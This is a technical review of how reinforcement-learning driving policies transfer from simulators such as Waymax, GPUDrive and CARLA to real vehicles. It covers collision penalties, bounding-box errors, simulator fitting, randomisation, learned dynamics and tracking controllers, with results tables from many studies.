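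When a reward penalises each timestep that two boxes overlap, the policy may minimise the penalty by accelerating after a collision, because a faster car gets out sooner. Under the DQN reward in Waymax, driving through a stopped car incurs a total penalty of about 18 at 5 m/s and about 6 at 15 m/s, although the faster crash would be far worse in reality.

Sisask and colleagues recorded who collided with whom during the last tenth of one training run. Both drivers had a *C* below 0.1 in 1% of pairs but 8% of collisions. One of the two drivers had a *C* below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, though only about 19% of random pairs would include such a driver. The other driver's *C* made little difference, probably because a careful driver has limited ability to avoid a careless one.

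These figures show that drivers with a low collision penalty collide more often. They don't show how many of those drivers went through another car on purpose, since a low penalty also makes it worthwhile to leave less room and accept an occasional scrape. Speeds and overlap times for the collisions would help to distinguish deliberate collisions from these scrapes.

The team wanted low-*C* drivers so that the policy would encounter varied traffic and become more robust. For the benchmark tests, they set *C* to its maximum of 1, where the same collision carries a penalty of at least 2.0 and ends the episode. The low-*C* drivers therefore give little reason to expect the tested policy to drive through cars.

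They do make the training traffic less realistic, though. A reckless human driver who hits someone leaves a wreck in the road, but a reckless driver in this simulator passes through the other vehicle and continues to the next waypoint. Stopping the low-*C* cars after a collision would keep their driving reckless but prevent them from passing through other vehicles. It would also mean that every collision delayed the car, whatever its coefficient.

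The GPUDrive policies were similarly rewarded for reaching a goal despite a collision, since one penalty still left a net reward of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Even so, they collided in only 0.44% of cases on unseen scenes, averaged by scene. A car can usually reach its goal without hitting anything and keep the full reward. *Building reliable sim driving agents* reports that when the goal was far away and time was short, the cars tried to squeeze past others and collided more often.

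### Overlaps that aren't the policy's fault

Some boxes overlap because the recording is wrong. When Waymax replays human drives, 0.61% of episodes register a collision, which Fu and colleagues attribute to noise in the boxes and the logs. If the recorded heading of a parked car is off by only 5°, its corners move about 20 cm sideways, so two neighbours with opposite errors can close a gap of 40 cm. Vinitsky and colleagues do report that most of Nocturne's initial overlaps occur in parking lots.

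Fu and colleagues treat the human figure as a lower bound on what a policy can achieve, but the bound isn't strict. Sisask and colleagues list Gigaflow's policy below it, at 0.43% in Waymax. A policy that leaves more room than the human did can avoid a collision that exists only because a bounding box is too wide.

Other overlaps happen because a vehicle suddenly appears. Waymo's recordings contain only what the recording car could detect, so vehicles disappear and reappear as other traffic hides them. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures in Waymax and found that in 20% of them, about eleven cases, a vehicle had appeared directly in front of the policy's car or inside it. Many of the 56 were collisions with the road edge, so sudden appearances account for roughly a third of the failures that involved another vehicle.

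If that share holds for the better of the two Tartu policies, which collided in 2.20% of episodes, sudden appearances caused collisions in about 0.7% of episodes. Gigaflow's total collision rate is lower than that, so a car that kept more distance or braked sooner could probably have avoided some of these collisions, though not those in which one car appeared inside another.

CARLA has similar faults. Sisask and colleagues counted 15 vehicle collisions there for one policy, one of which had already begun when the route started. The policy's only collision with a pedestrian happened after the pedestrian appeared on the road close to the car.

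Designers can prevent many of these cases. Nocturne keeps only vehicles that are present at the first timestep. By default, PufferDrive sends a car back to its starting point when it reaches its goal, and removes all other policy-driven cars so that the returning car can't land on one. The car's policy then trains on an empty road for the rest of the episode, and later collisions don't count towards the score.

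### Shrinking the boxes

Another way to tolerate noise is to test slightly smaller rectangles. Nocturne did this when counting vehicles whose recorded path crossed a road edge marked as impassable, which were about 3% of the total. To avoid false alarms, it shrank each vehicle, apparently to 10% of its width and 30% of its length, so a 4.5 m car would become a strip 1.35 m long and 18 cm wide. The paper describes the shrinking as part of this count and does not mention it for the ordinary collision test.

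The papers on Waymax and GPUDrive and the PufferDrive guides don't mention shrinking the boxes either. But a scale factor is a single number in the code and easy to leave out of a paper, so anyone comparing collision rates should look for one. If a simulator tested boxes at 70% of their true length and width, two cars side by side could overlap by 54 cm before it registered a collision. In right-angle crossings with random timing, it would detect 30% fewer contacts for the same driving. The remaining contacts would also be shorter, so more of them would fall between timesteps and be missed.

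Shrinking the boxes by a few centimetres is reasonable when they come from noisy recordings. When the simulator sets the cars' sizes, there is no measurement error to allow for, and shrinking the boxes only trains the policy to drive too close.

### What a rectangle leaves out

Door mirrors stick out 10 to 20 cm on each side of a typical car. If the bounding box follows the bodywork and leaves them out, two simulated cars can pass 15 cm apart without a collision, while the mirrors of real cars would hit each other. At the corners, the box is too large. A bumper corner rounded to a radius of 0.5 m lies about 20 cm inside the corner of the box, so some of the corner collisions that a simulator reports would be near misses on a real road.

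Height causes stranger collision errors. Waymax compares boxes as seen from above, so it counts a car on a bridge as colliding with a car passing underneath. In CARLA, the box around a light pole extends over the lane. Sisask and colleagues found these boxes hard to model, so they left the poles out of the policy's observations, and the policy occasionally hit them.

A box test also doesn't measure how severe a collision is. Touching a bumper at walking pace and crashing head-on both count as one overlap. The Tartu penalty grows with the car's own speed rather than the speed at which the two cars meet. A driver at 20 m/s who nudges a car travelling the same way at 19 m/s gets a penalty of 3*C*. Two drivers who meet head-on at 10 m/s get 2*C* each, although they close at 20 m/s instead of 1 m/s. For cars of equal mass, the energy available to do damage grows with the square of the closing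 speed, so it is 400 times as great in the head-on collision, where each driver's penalty is smaller. The simulator already has both velocities, so a penalty based on the difference between them would take almost no extra computation.

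## Training methods that help policies transfer to real vehicles

A policy trained in simulation learns how the simulated car responds to each command, but a real car responds differently. Engineers can address this by fitting the simulator to a particular car, by varying the simulated car so that the policy can't depend on one exact response, or by replacing the vehicle equations with a network trained on more realistic motion. They can also keep the simple simulator and use a separate controller to make the real car follow the simulated one.

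### Fitting the simulator to the car

Parameter identification means choosing the simulator's constants so that it reproduces recorded driving. Ilie and colleagues did this for the one-tenth-scale car they taught to recover from skids. They measured its mass, wheelbase, outer dimensions, steering stops and the split of drive torque between the axles. That left 29 parameters they couldn't measure directly, 21 of which are tyre coefficients. The others are the yaw and wheel inertias, the height of the centre of gravity, the effective wheel radius, the limits on acceleration and steering rate, and the time constants of the steering and speed lag.

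To find these values, they drove the car by hand, recorded its motion and cut the recordings into windows of 1.5 seconds. For each window, they started the simulated car in the measured state, fed it the recorded commands and compared the two motions. The best parameters θ are those that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{c} k_c\,\big\lVert x_c^{\text{sim}}(\theta) - x_c^{\text{real}}\big\rVert^2.$$

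Here *c* indexes the recorded signals: forward and sideways speed, yaw rate, wheel speed, position, heading, and the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. The weights $k_c$ keep signals with large numerical values from dominating the sum.

The simulator has no formula for how the error changes with each parameter, so the team used a search method called CMA-ES. It draws a batch of parameter sets from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the sets with the smallest errors. The team then checked the result on recordings the search hadn't used.

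The windows are short because errors accumulate. After ten seconds without correction, even a good model's predicted state may be far from the real car's, but a policy that acts a hundred times a second mainly depends on accurate predictions for the next second or so.

A fit to the whole car also corrects for effects that the model leaves out. Aertssen and colleagues had to reduce the Leaf's measured tyre stiffness to allow for flex elsewhere in the car, but a fit to recorded driving would have given the lower value even if nobody knew about the flex. However, the fitted value no longer describes the tyre alone, so it may be wrong after a change of load or suspension.

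The recordings must also include the car sliding, because gentle driving reveals almost nothing about where grip runs out. Making a car slide is easy with a model in a laboratory and much harder with a full-size car.

Ilie and colleagues used the fitted simulator to train a policy to race, then trained it for another 50 million steps to recover from skids. They tested it against a Stanley controller, a standard steering formula for following a path. They replayed recorded commands to put the real car into each skid at 3 to 4 m/s, and the car then had to straighten out within a lane 2.2 m wide.

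| Skid | Typical angle between heading and travel | Typical yaw rate | Policy recovered | Stanley controller recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6° | 45°/s | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Medium | 19° | 92°/s | 28 of 29 | 4 of 30 |
| Hard | 28° | 120°/s | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The policy transferred, since it handled skids on the real car after encountering them only in simulation. But the Stanley controller was a weak baseline, because it controls only steering and the team ran it at a constant speed. The real-car test also didn't include a policy trained without the fitted parameters, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from the fit.

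Ilie and colleagues say that identification narrows the gap between simulation and reality but doesn't close it, because the model is imperfect and the car changes with battery charge and tyre wear. They therefore also varied seven of the least certain or most influential parameters during training. The test path was straight, and a motion-capture system measured the car's position 200 times a second. A road car wouldn't have these advantages, and would have to estimate its sideways speed from its own sensors while skidding.

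A much cruder fit can be enough at low speed. Zaim and colleagues matched only the steering acceleration limits of their 100 kg robot, and their policy typically made the same two corrective movements before reaching its target in both simulators and in reality. The closest evidence for full-size cars is the car-park test by Voogd and colleagues, where a policy trained on a detailed vehicle model stayed closer to its path than one trained on a kinematic bicycle model.

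### Randomising the vehicle

Domain randomisation changes the simulated car between episodes, so the policy has to learn to drive a range of cars. It doesn't require measurements of the real car, although somebody has to choose the range.

The Tartu simulator multiplies each vehicle's steering and acceleration commands by a steering gain and an acceleration gain, both drawn uniformly from 0.9 to 1.1. For a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase, a 10° steering command then produces a turning radius between 14.4 m and 17.7 m, compared with 15.9 m when the gain is 1. If the policy held that command through a right-angle bend, the car could end up 1.8 m wide of where a gain of 1 would have put it.

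The policy doesn't observe either gain. Sisask and colleagues report that steering errors at first kept their policies from making meaningful progress in CARLA, and that the gains were crucial for overcoming these errors.

It is a little surprising that such a small variation helped so much, since a gain between 0.9 and 1.1 doesn't much resemble CARLA's suspension or its gradual response to commands. The variation probably helped by changing how the policy corrects errors. If a command always has the same effect, the policy can learn to remove a whole error in one step, which fails when the car responds more strongly or more slowly. With hidden gains, the policy has to learn corrections that still work when the car turns 10% too far.

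Sisask and colleagues don't give CARLA scores for policies trained without the gains, so we don't know how large the improvement was. Even with the gains, the policies didn't drive well in CARLA. On one standard set of routes, their transformer completed 84% of the average route and their other network 56%, while Gigaflow's policy completed 97%. The failures include wrong turns at junctions and stops in tight bends, and the team blames some of these on unfamiliar maps.

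The transformer has no memory, so it can't estimate a gain by comparing earlier commands with the car's response. It still completed more of each route than the other network, which has a memory. The two networks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of memory, but a policy can evidently transfer without estimating the gains.

Some other systems show the vehicle's parameters to the policy:

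| System | What varies | Range | Policy observes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartu (Sisask and colleagues) | steering and acceleration gains | 0.9 to 1.1 | no |
| Tartu (Sisask and colleagues) | friction coefficient | 0.7 to 1.3 | no |
| Skid recovery (Ilie and colleagues) | steering lag, actuator limits, four tyre coefficients | usually within 5%, at most 15% | no |
| Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues) | response to jerk commands | 0.8 to 1.25 | yes |
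| *TerraTransfer* (Xiong and colleagues) | throttle, steering, acceleration and velocity coefficients | 0.5 to 1.5 | yes |

A policy that observes the parameters can adapt its driving to each car. If a car's steering coefficient is 0.5, the policy can immediately command twice the angle it would use at a coefficient of 1. This makes it practical to train on a wide range of parameter values. In the simulator that Xiong and colleagues use, the strongest steering response is three times the weakest. If the policy couldn't observe the coefficient, the same command might barely turn one car and send another across the road.

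However, a policy that takes vehicle parameters as inputs needs the right values for the real car. A wrong value could be worse than none, because the policy has learned to rely on it. A single coefficient also can't describe steering that responds late, or differently at different speeds. If the parameters are hidden from the policy, nobody has to supply them, but the policy has to drive every car in the range in much the same way, which probably makes it more cautious than it needs to be with any one of them.

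Gigaflow's policy did far better than the Tartu policies in CARLA, but it is also about ten times larger and was trained using CARLA's maps, so the scores don't show which approach is better.

Too much randomisation also worsens driving performance. Czechmanowski and colleagues tested several versions of randomisation on their one-eighth-scale race car, running 20 laps with each. A moderate amount helped even with a carefully fitted vehicle model. Varying all the model's parameters gave slower laps and larger off-track errors than varying only friction. They conclude that fast driving still needs an accurate model, because randomisation can't fully make up for a poor one.

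Randomisation can't supply an effect that the simulator leaves out. If the simulated wheels respond instantly, for example, randomly scaling the steering command never exposes the policy to a delay. *KlaskTron* (2026) shows this kind of failure, though in a robot that plays a tabletop game rather than in a vehicle. Policies trained with idealised motors and randomisation failed on the real robot, while policies trained with a realistic motor model worked without any randomisation.

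### Learning the dynamics

The motor model in *KlaskTron* is a small neural network trained on 12.5 minutes of recorded motion. It predicts how the robot will move from the last ten timesteps (0.2 seconds). This history means it can reproduce both delay and gradual response without a hand-written equation for either.

The same idea can replace the vehicle model of a driving simulator. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (Gu, Chitta and colleagues, 2026) used BeamNG.tech, a detailed simulator that computes how a car's parts flex and how its tyres grip. Reinforcement learning directly in BeamNG.tech was too slow. It ran at about two steps per second, so 150 million steps would have taken more than two years.

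A person drove in BeamNG for eight hours, half on asphalt and half on roads that switched between asphalt and ice. Networks trained on this data learned to predict the car's next movement from its last 1.2 seconds of motion and commands, and these networks then moved the cars in GPUDrive. Training the policies there took seven hours, at about 6,000 steps per second. The finished policies then drove in BeamNG without further training.

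These policies receive a planned path with target speeds and set the throttle, brake and steering to follow it. For the test, the plan was the fastest lap of a real 2.8 km racing circuit.

Gu and colleagues compared three vehicle models on asphalt. The first was a kinematic bicycle model with a learned response to throttle and steering. The second was a dynamic bicycle model with Magic Formula tyres, in which a network estimated the uncertain parameters within physical bounds. The third was a transformer with no built-in physics. The prediction error below is the distance between predicted and actual positions after ten steps. The other columns describe how the policies drove in BeamNG.

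| Vehicle model in training | Prediction error after 1 s | Distance from path | Steering change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic bicycle | 0.54 m | 0.09 m | 1.8% of full lock |
| Dynamic bicycle | 0.33 m | 0.09 m | 0.7% of full lock |
| Transformer | 0.21 m | 0.09 m | 3.4% of full lock |

All three policies completed the lap and stayed equally close to the path. But the policy trained on the transformer, the model that predicted motion best, had the most unsteady steering, nearly five times as unsteady as with the dynamic bicycle. In GPUDrive, the transformer-trained policy also had the highest collision rate, 1.67% compared with 0.54% for the dynamic bicycle. Gu and colleagues conclude that prediction accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is good for training, and that researchers should also judge it by the policies it produces.

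They suggest that a policy may exploit small errors in a very flexible model. This is plausible, because the transformer learned only from human driving. Early in training, a policy gives commands that no human would, and the recordings don't show how the car would respond to them. If the transformer wrongly predicts that such a command moves the car in a helpful way, training reinforces the command. Testing the transformer on more human driving wouldn't reveal the error. A dynamic bicycle model at least limits the tyres' grip, whatever the command.

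One possible remedy is to let the trained policy drive in BeamNG, record what happens and retrain the vehicle model on the new data. Gu and colleagues mention this but leave it for later work.

The results also depended on what the policy observed. The policies in the table received forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate. With only a single speed, the distance from the path rose to 0.26 m for the kinematic bicycle and 0.50 m for the transformer, but only to 0.10 m for the dynamic bicycle. A single speed doesn't distinguish a car moving forwards from one sliding. With all three values, even a policy trained on a model without slip could correct for slip.

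Driving on ice was much harder. Gu and colleagues added seven ice patches to the circuit and measured how far each policy got before the car spun. For this test, they also used vehicle models that respond to the type of surface, including a dynamic bicycle model with a learned correction.

| Vehicle model in training | Surfaces in training | Surface label shown to policy | Distance before losing control |
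|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic bicycle with correction | asphalt | no | 40% |
| Dynamic bicycle with correction | asphalt and ice | no | 83% |
| Dynamic bicycle with correction | asphalt and ice | yes | 29% |
| Transformer | asphalt | no | 19% |
| Transformer | asphalt and ice | no | 59% |
| Transformer | asphalt and ice | yes | 54% |

Practice on ice at least doubled the distance for both models. The labels give some evidence on whether to show a policy the properties of its car and road. Policies that observed the correct surface did much worse than those that didn't with the dynamic bicycle, and worse with the transformer too, though that difference is well within the spread between runs. Gu and colleagues explain that the label tied the policy to the learned model's version of ice, which differs from BeamNG's. Without the label, the policy had to react to the car's actual sideways speed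 and yaw rate.

No policy completed the average run on ice. This may be partly because the target path and speeds came from a racing lap on a dry track, and some of them may have been impossible on ice. The whole test also took place in simulation, with BeamNG used both to generate the data and to evaluate the policies. Applying the method to a real car would require recording hours of driving in that car, including slides on ice.

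### Leaving the dynamics to a tracking controller

The remaining method keeps the simulated car even though it is too simple. The policy uses it to plan a path, and a conventional controller makes the real car follow that path. Polack and colleagues divided the work this way for their kinematic planner, and Steinecker and colleagues, at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, did so with a learned policy on a full-size car.

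One method trains a policy to follow a path on a kinematic bicycle model, with a steering-rate limit of 0.5 rad/s and a reward that discourages speeds that cause too much lateral acceleration. A million samples of the policy's driving are then used to train a second network, which predicts the next four seconds of commands instead of only the next command.

On the road, the computer runs a virtual car beside the real one. The virtual car starts at the real car's position, obeys the network's commands and moves by the kinematic equations. Its recent and predicted path is the target for the real car. The Stanley controller steers towards this path. In its usual form, the steering angle is

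$$\delta = \psi_e + \arctan\frac{k\,e}{v},$$

where $\psi_e$ is the heading error, *e* the sideways distance from the path, *v* the speed and *k* a gain. The first term points the car along the path and the second brings it back. Dividing by speed makes the correction gentler on fast roads. With *k* = 1 per second, an error of 10 cm adds 5.7° of steering at 1 m/s and 0.6° at 10 m/s.

A second formula controls the speed:

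$$a_{\text{real}} = a_{\text{virtual}} + 1.5\,\Delta s + 1.0\,\Delta v.$$

The real car aims for the position that the virtual car had one timestep (0.1 s) earlier. Δ*s* is its distance behind that position and Δ*v* is how much slower it is going. If it is 0.5 m behind and 0.3 m/s too slow, it accelerates by an extra 1.05 m/s².

Sometimes this isn't enough. If the real car falls more than two timesteps behind, the virtual car pauses until the real car catches up. If the real car overtakes the virtual one, the virtual car takes two steps at once, which is possible because the network has already predicted the following commands.

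The team tested the system on a closed 1.9 km route at speeds of up to 11 m/s (40 km/h).

| Difference between real and virtual car | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 2.9 cm | 18.5 cm |
| Position along the path | 6.8 cm | 50 cm |
| Speed | 0.11 m/s | 0.71 m/s |

The largest errors happened as the car set off, and the virtual car had to pause several times in the first three seconds. After that, the sideways error stayed below 10 cm. These errors are small for a policy trained without tyre behaviour, delays or a real engine.

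Steinecker and colleagues measure only how well the real car copied the virtual one, though, and deliberately leave the policy's own driving out of the evaluation. If the virtual car had cut a corner, the real car could have cut it too and still scored well. The task was to follow a recorded path at the speed of a human driver.

A follow-up, *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026), again used a bicycle model to train a policy, which also had to avoid stationary obstacles on roads, gravel and grass. The same network drove two vehicles, weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes, for a total of 17.3 km at up to 33.6 km/h without human intervention, although training had used only the lighter vehicle's wheelbase. The heavier vehicle drove in the rain and stopped during its last lap because its obstacle detection had become too cautious.

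*MILER* also reports a test without the tracking controller, in which Steinecker and colleagues sent the policy's commands directly to the heavier vehicle. The vehicle sometimes oscillated strongly and reacted late. In the example they show, it failed to get round the first curve and stopped in front of an obstacle. Because the policy, vehicle and simulator were the same, this is good evidence that the controller made the difference, though the paper gives no failure rate.

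The method works because the policy always drives the virtual car it trained on. In *MILER*, the software shifts the obstacle map so that the policy receives it relative to the virtual car's position. The tracking controller handles delay, lag and tyre slip, and engineers can adjust it for another vehicle without retraining the policy. In a separate test on a simple route with identical maps, the virtual and real vehicles' paths were 8 cm apart on average.

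The virtual car has to stay within what the real car can do. *MILER* limits acceleration and braking to 2 m/s², steering rate to 0.2 rad/s and lateral acceleration to 3 m/s². These limits make the plan easy to follow but rule out emergency manoeuvres. At 30 km/h, the virtual car needs 21.4 m to stop, while a real car braking at 8 m/s² needs a little over 4 m once its brakes engage. A vehicle that used this method in traffic would need either a separate emergency braking system or looser limits and a better controller.

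### What a tracking controller can't rescue

A tracking controller can correct errors in how the real car follows a plan, but it can't increase the tyres' grip. Suppose the virtual car takes a bend of 15 m radius at 15 m/s. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.9, the tightest circle the real car can follow at that speed has a radius of 25 m. The real car is 0.8 m from the virtual car after half a second and 3 m away after a full second.

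The Stanley controller responds to the growing error by steering further into the bend, which doesn't help once the front tyres are past their peak grip. Meanwhile, the speed controller keeps targeting the speed that caused the problem.

Pausing the virtual car doesn't help either, because it gives the real car more time but no more grip. Even when the real car could follow the plan at a slower pace, extra time helps only if the surroundings stay still. A car that reaches an empty parking space half a second late can still park in it, but a gap in moving traffic may have closed.

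Steinecker and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment may fail when the real and virtual cars behave very differently, as in a drift. They suggest resetting the virtual car to the real car's position when the sideways error becomes too large, so that the controller stops trying to follow a path it can't reach. But the kinematic model would still allow the same tight turn at 15 m/s, so the policy could immediately plan it again.

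The plan itself therefore has to stay within the available grip, either through a friction cap in training or through a limit on the virtual car. *MILER*'s limit of 3 m/s² leaves a comfortable margin on a wet road, and the two vehicles never exceeded 2.2 m/s² in the tests. On packed snow with μ = 0.2, the tyres can supply only 2.0 m/s², so the same limit would allow plans that no controller could carry out.

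## Which simplifications matter most for a real vehicle

Researchers could measure directly which simplifications matter most by starting with a simulator that includes a friction limit, a steering-rate limit, delay and lag, mass and yaw inertia, and a short timestep. For each of these features, they would train a new policy from scratch with only that feature removed, then drive it on a real car. They could judge how much the feature matters by how much worse the policy drove than one trained in the full simulator.

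On a small car, the driving itself would take little time. Five simulators that each leave out one effect, plus the complete simulator, would produce 18 policies with three random seeds each. A lap takes about 6 s on the track that Czechmanowski and colleagues used for their one-eighth-scale car, so 20 laps with every policy would take 36 minutes. Removing one effect at a time would miss interactions between effects. For example, a steering-rate limit matters less at speed if the simulator already limits friction. Testing all 32 combinations would need 96 policies and a little over three hours of driving.

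Only a few published studies seem to change one simplification at a time and then test on a real car. Most of them use small cars, and none covers the whole list.

### Single changes tested on small cars

Czechmanowski and colleagues came closest to running this experiment. They kept the car and the track the same and changed one design choice per policy. Leaving actuator lag out of the vehicle model made the average lap 18% slower. A conventional controller that planned ahead with the same model, including the lag, was only 0.6% slower than the best policy, so omitting the lag affected lap time far more than the choice between a learned policy and a conventional controller.

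The team kept friction and mass in the simulator and varied both in its randomisation tests, using random factors with a standard deviation of 0, 2, 5 or 10%. When only friction varied, more variation tended to make laps slower, but the car strayed off the track less. The team chose 2% for its other tests, which keeps friction within 4% of the fitted value in 95% of episodes.

That is far smaller than the Tartu simulator's range of 0.7 to 1.3. Unlike a road car, a race car on one indoor track can rely on nearly constant grip. Because mass varied together with everything else, the test doesn't show how much an error in mass alone matters.

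In *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality*, Chisari, Liniger and colleagues (2020) used a much smaller car, at 1:43 scale, on an 18 m track with 13 turns and solid walls. Their simulator used a dynamic bicycle model with Magic Formula tyres, but it left out load transfer and the link between braking grip and cornering grip. They compensated for the second omission with a reward that penalised driving that would demand too much of both kinds of grip at once. This kept the policy away from motions that the simulator modelled incorrectly.

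To account for the remaining errors, they multiplied the simulated changes in speed and yaw rate by random factors. The factor for forward speed ranged from −0.5 to 2.5, so the simulated car could speed up 2.5 times as fast as the model predicted, or slow down when the model predicted it would speed up. These ranges covered about 80% of the errors the team found in recorded driving, and wider ranges made the policies too cautious. The real car couldn't complete a lap with a policy trained without the random factors.

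All the policies commanded the rate of change of steering and motor power, with the steering rate limited to 3.5 rad/s. They differed in how training discouraged abrupt commands. One was trained with no additional smoothing, one with a penalty on large network weights, and one with a penalty on large commands built into the policy update.

| Driver | Simulated lap | Real lap | Time too close to the walls, per real lap |
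|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, no additional smoothing | 10.0 s | 13.53 s | 2.15 s |
| Policy, penalty on network weights | 9.8 s | 13.18 s | 1.79 s |
| Policy, penalty on commands | 9.8 s | 11.43 s | 1.07 s |
| Conventional controller | 8.7 s | 10.57 s | 1.53 s |

The penalty on commands saved 0.2 s per lap in simulation and 2.1 s on the real car. Chisari and colleagues explain that abrupt commands cause effects that are hard to model, such as load transfer, so a policy that avoids such commands is less affected by the missing physics. This suggests that smooth commands can partly replace a better vehicle model. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of delay, because the team's software compensated for it separately.

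Simulation can also give the wrong impression of which parts of the training matter. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) trained policies to hold a car in a drift, leaving out one kind of random variation at a time. Each policy then attempted 100 simulated figure-eights.

| Variation left out of training | Success in simulation | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.15 m |
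| Tyre parameters | 73% | 0.16 m |
| Starting state | 46% | 0.23 m |
| Random disturbances to the motion | 80% | 0.16 m |
| Path to follow | 73% | 0.22 m |

With 100 attempts, a success rate near 75% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so only the drop to 46% is clear. Only the policy trained with everything transferred to the real vehicle, although in simulation varying the tyres appeared to make no difference and disturbances appeared to do slight harm. The paper attributes the transfer to the disturbances, which prepare the policy for effects the simulator lacks.

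### Slow driving in full-size cars

At low speed, tyres have little influence on how a car moves. Taking a bend of 15 m radius at 20 km/h requires about 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration, well inside the range where the kinematic bicycle model is accurate on a dry road. A real car's delay and steering response still differ from a simulated car's.

*Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test on a full-size car. The test is now mainly of historical interest, but it compared more design choices than most later ones. The researchers trained ten kinds of policy in CARLA and tested them on nine real routes, totalling 2.5 km, at 15 to 30 km/h. The policies steered from a single front camera, and a conventional controller kept the speed constant. Over more than 400 test drives, the researchers recorded the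 share of each route that the car drove without a human taking over.

The team had already set CARLA's steering delay and largest steering angle to match the real car, so the study doesn't show what happens when a simulator leaves these out. They also trained two kinds of policy with random changes in steering response, latency and target speed, and both drove poorly on the real car. The policy with memory did slightly worse than the one without, although memory should help a policy identify which car it is driving.

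This seems to contradict the Tartu team's report that random steering and acceleration gains were crucial in CARLA. Osiński and colleagues may already have matched the most important properties of their car, so that more variation made the task harder without correcting much. They themselves suspect that their randomisation ranges fitted the real car badly, or that the larger networks overfitted.

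Policies that chose from a fixed set of steering angles wobbled badly from side to side. More training, with a penalty on large network weights and less random exploration, almost removed the wobble. As with the miniature race car, training had a large effect on how smoothly the policy steered. Coarse steering steps are an unlikely cause of the wobble, because the angles were only 0.6° apart near the centre and the car in the tests used a probability-weighted average of them, which could take any value in between.

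The worst of the ten policies was the one trained with less variation in weather, image quality and camera noise, a change unrelated to vehicle dynamics. In earlier trials, policies trained only on maps with double road markings failed to respond to single ones. For a slow car that steers by camera, the appearance of the simulated road can matter more than the vehicle physics.

That objection to concentrating on vehicle models is fair, but it applies less directly to policies trained in PufferDrive or Gigaflow, which receive the positions of other vehicles instead of images. On a real car, other software has to supply those positions, and its errors will affect the policy too. The comparison also made dynamics look like less of a problem, because the team had already corrected two of the largest differences.

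Later work on full-size cars modelled the response to commands more explicitly. *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a training simulator that includes the delay in a real car's response. The simulated and real responses still differed somewhat.

Voogd and colleagues, who compared two vehicle models on a small electric car, also tested a third policy that used the detailed model without fine-tuning on real-world data. It strayed 52.5 cm from the path on average, compared with 49 cm for the kinematic policy and 35 cm for the policy with both the detailed model and fine-tuning. In this test, a detailed model without real data was no better than a simple one. The best policy's average error also varied by route, from 21 cm on one path to 59 cm on another, a much larger difference than the 14 cm between the two vehicle models.

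### Near the grip limit

A simulator that includes tyre forces can still model them inaccurately. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to park a remote-controlled race car at a given spot as fast as possible. The simulator modelled the motor and the tyre forces, and the policy parked successfully in simulation. On the real car, it often overshot the target. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate modelling of drifts.

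Even a small error in the friction coefficient matters. A car that brakes from 3 m/s with a coefficient of 0.5 stops in 0.92 m. If the coefficient is really 0.4, it needs 1.15 m. The policy earned its bonus for coming within 30 cm of the target, and the extra 23 cm uses up most of that tolerance.

Both learning algorithms that As and colleagues tried lost much of their performance on the real car, so the choice of algorithm wasn't the main cause. Continued training on the real car corrected the overshoot after 20 attempts. At 250 steps per attempt and 60 steps per second, that is less than a minute and a half of driving. This was possible because a small car can safely miss a parking spot many times. Chisari and colleagues also continued training on their real car, and three hours of driving reduced the average lap time from 11.43 to 11.01 s and the time spent too close to the walls from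 1.07 to 0.44 s.

Friction is easier to isolate in simulation. As and colleagues also trained a policy on a partly kinematic bicycle model and then continued training in a simulator with tyre friction. After the switch, learning became unstable with the usual frequent policy updates but stayed stable with smaller, less frequent ones. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) replaced the hard racing tyres on a simulated car with soft ones, without retraining the policy, and the car then spent far more timesteps off the course. Soft racing tyres normally grip better than hard ones, so the policy probably failed because the car responded differently, not because the tyres lacked grip.

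In a third comparison, *R-CARLA* (2025) replaced CARLA's whole vehicle dynamics model, and the difference between simulated and real lap times for an automated go-kart fell from 5.48 s to 1.03 s. This shows that CARLA's standard physics can be far from a particular vehicle's behaviour, but it doesn't show which part of the physics was responsible.

The most extreme manoeuvre tested on a full-size car is the J-turn, in which a car drives backwards, spins through 180° and continues forwards in the same direction of travel. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests a learned schedule for it. The schedule sets fixed commands for five phases, and the speed and heading at which the car moves from one phase to the next, rather than choosing a new command at every timestep. The developers had tuned it on simulated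 dry asphalt, where it succeeded in 90% of trials.

The team ran 1,152 trials in CARLA with different weather, starting conditions and switching points, and only 16.9% were acceptable. They then ran two J-turns with an instrumented Mini Cooper S in a parking lot, at about 6 m/s.

| Measure | Acceptable simulated trials, average | Real run 1 | Real run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 181.6° | 179.3° | 170.7° |
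| Peak yaw rate | 150°/s | 40°/s | 128°/s |
| Peak lateral acceleration | 17.0 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² |
| Peak roll angle | 0.25° | 2.63° | 1.94° |

The real peak yaw rates were 27% and 85% of the simulated average. Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that geometric measures, such as change of heading, transfer directly and that yaw rate transfers after a correction for speed, but that forces and roll don't transfer.

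Only part of this conclusion has strong support. The speed correction uses a different set of 98 simulated runs, with a peak yaw rate of 208°/s and a top speed of 12.8 m/s. The real car reached 5.6 m/s, so if yaw rate grows in proportion to speed, it should have peaked at about 91°/s. The first real run peaked at less than half that rate, and the second at about 40% more. The correction explains much of the difference between simulation and reality, but two runs that disagree by a factor of three can't confirm it.

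The agreement in geometry is also less informative than it looks. The angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel peaked at 88° in reality and about 85° in simulation. But the team calculated the real angle from the change in heading, assuming that the direction of travel stayed nearly constant. With that method, any half turn gives a peak close to 90°.

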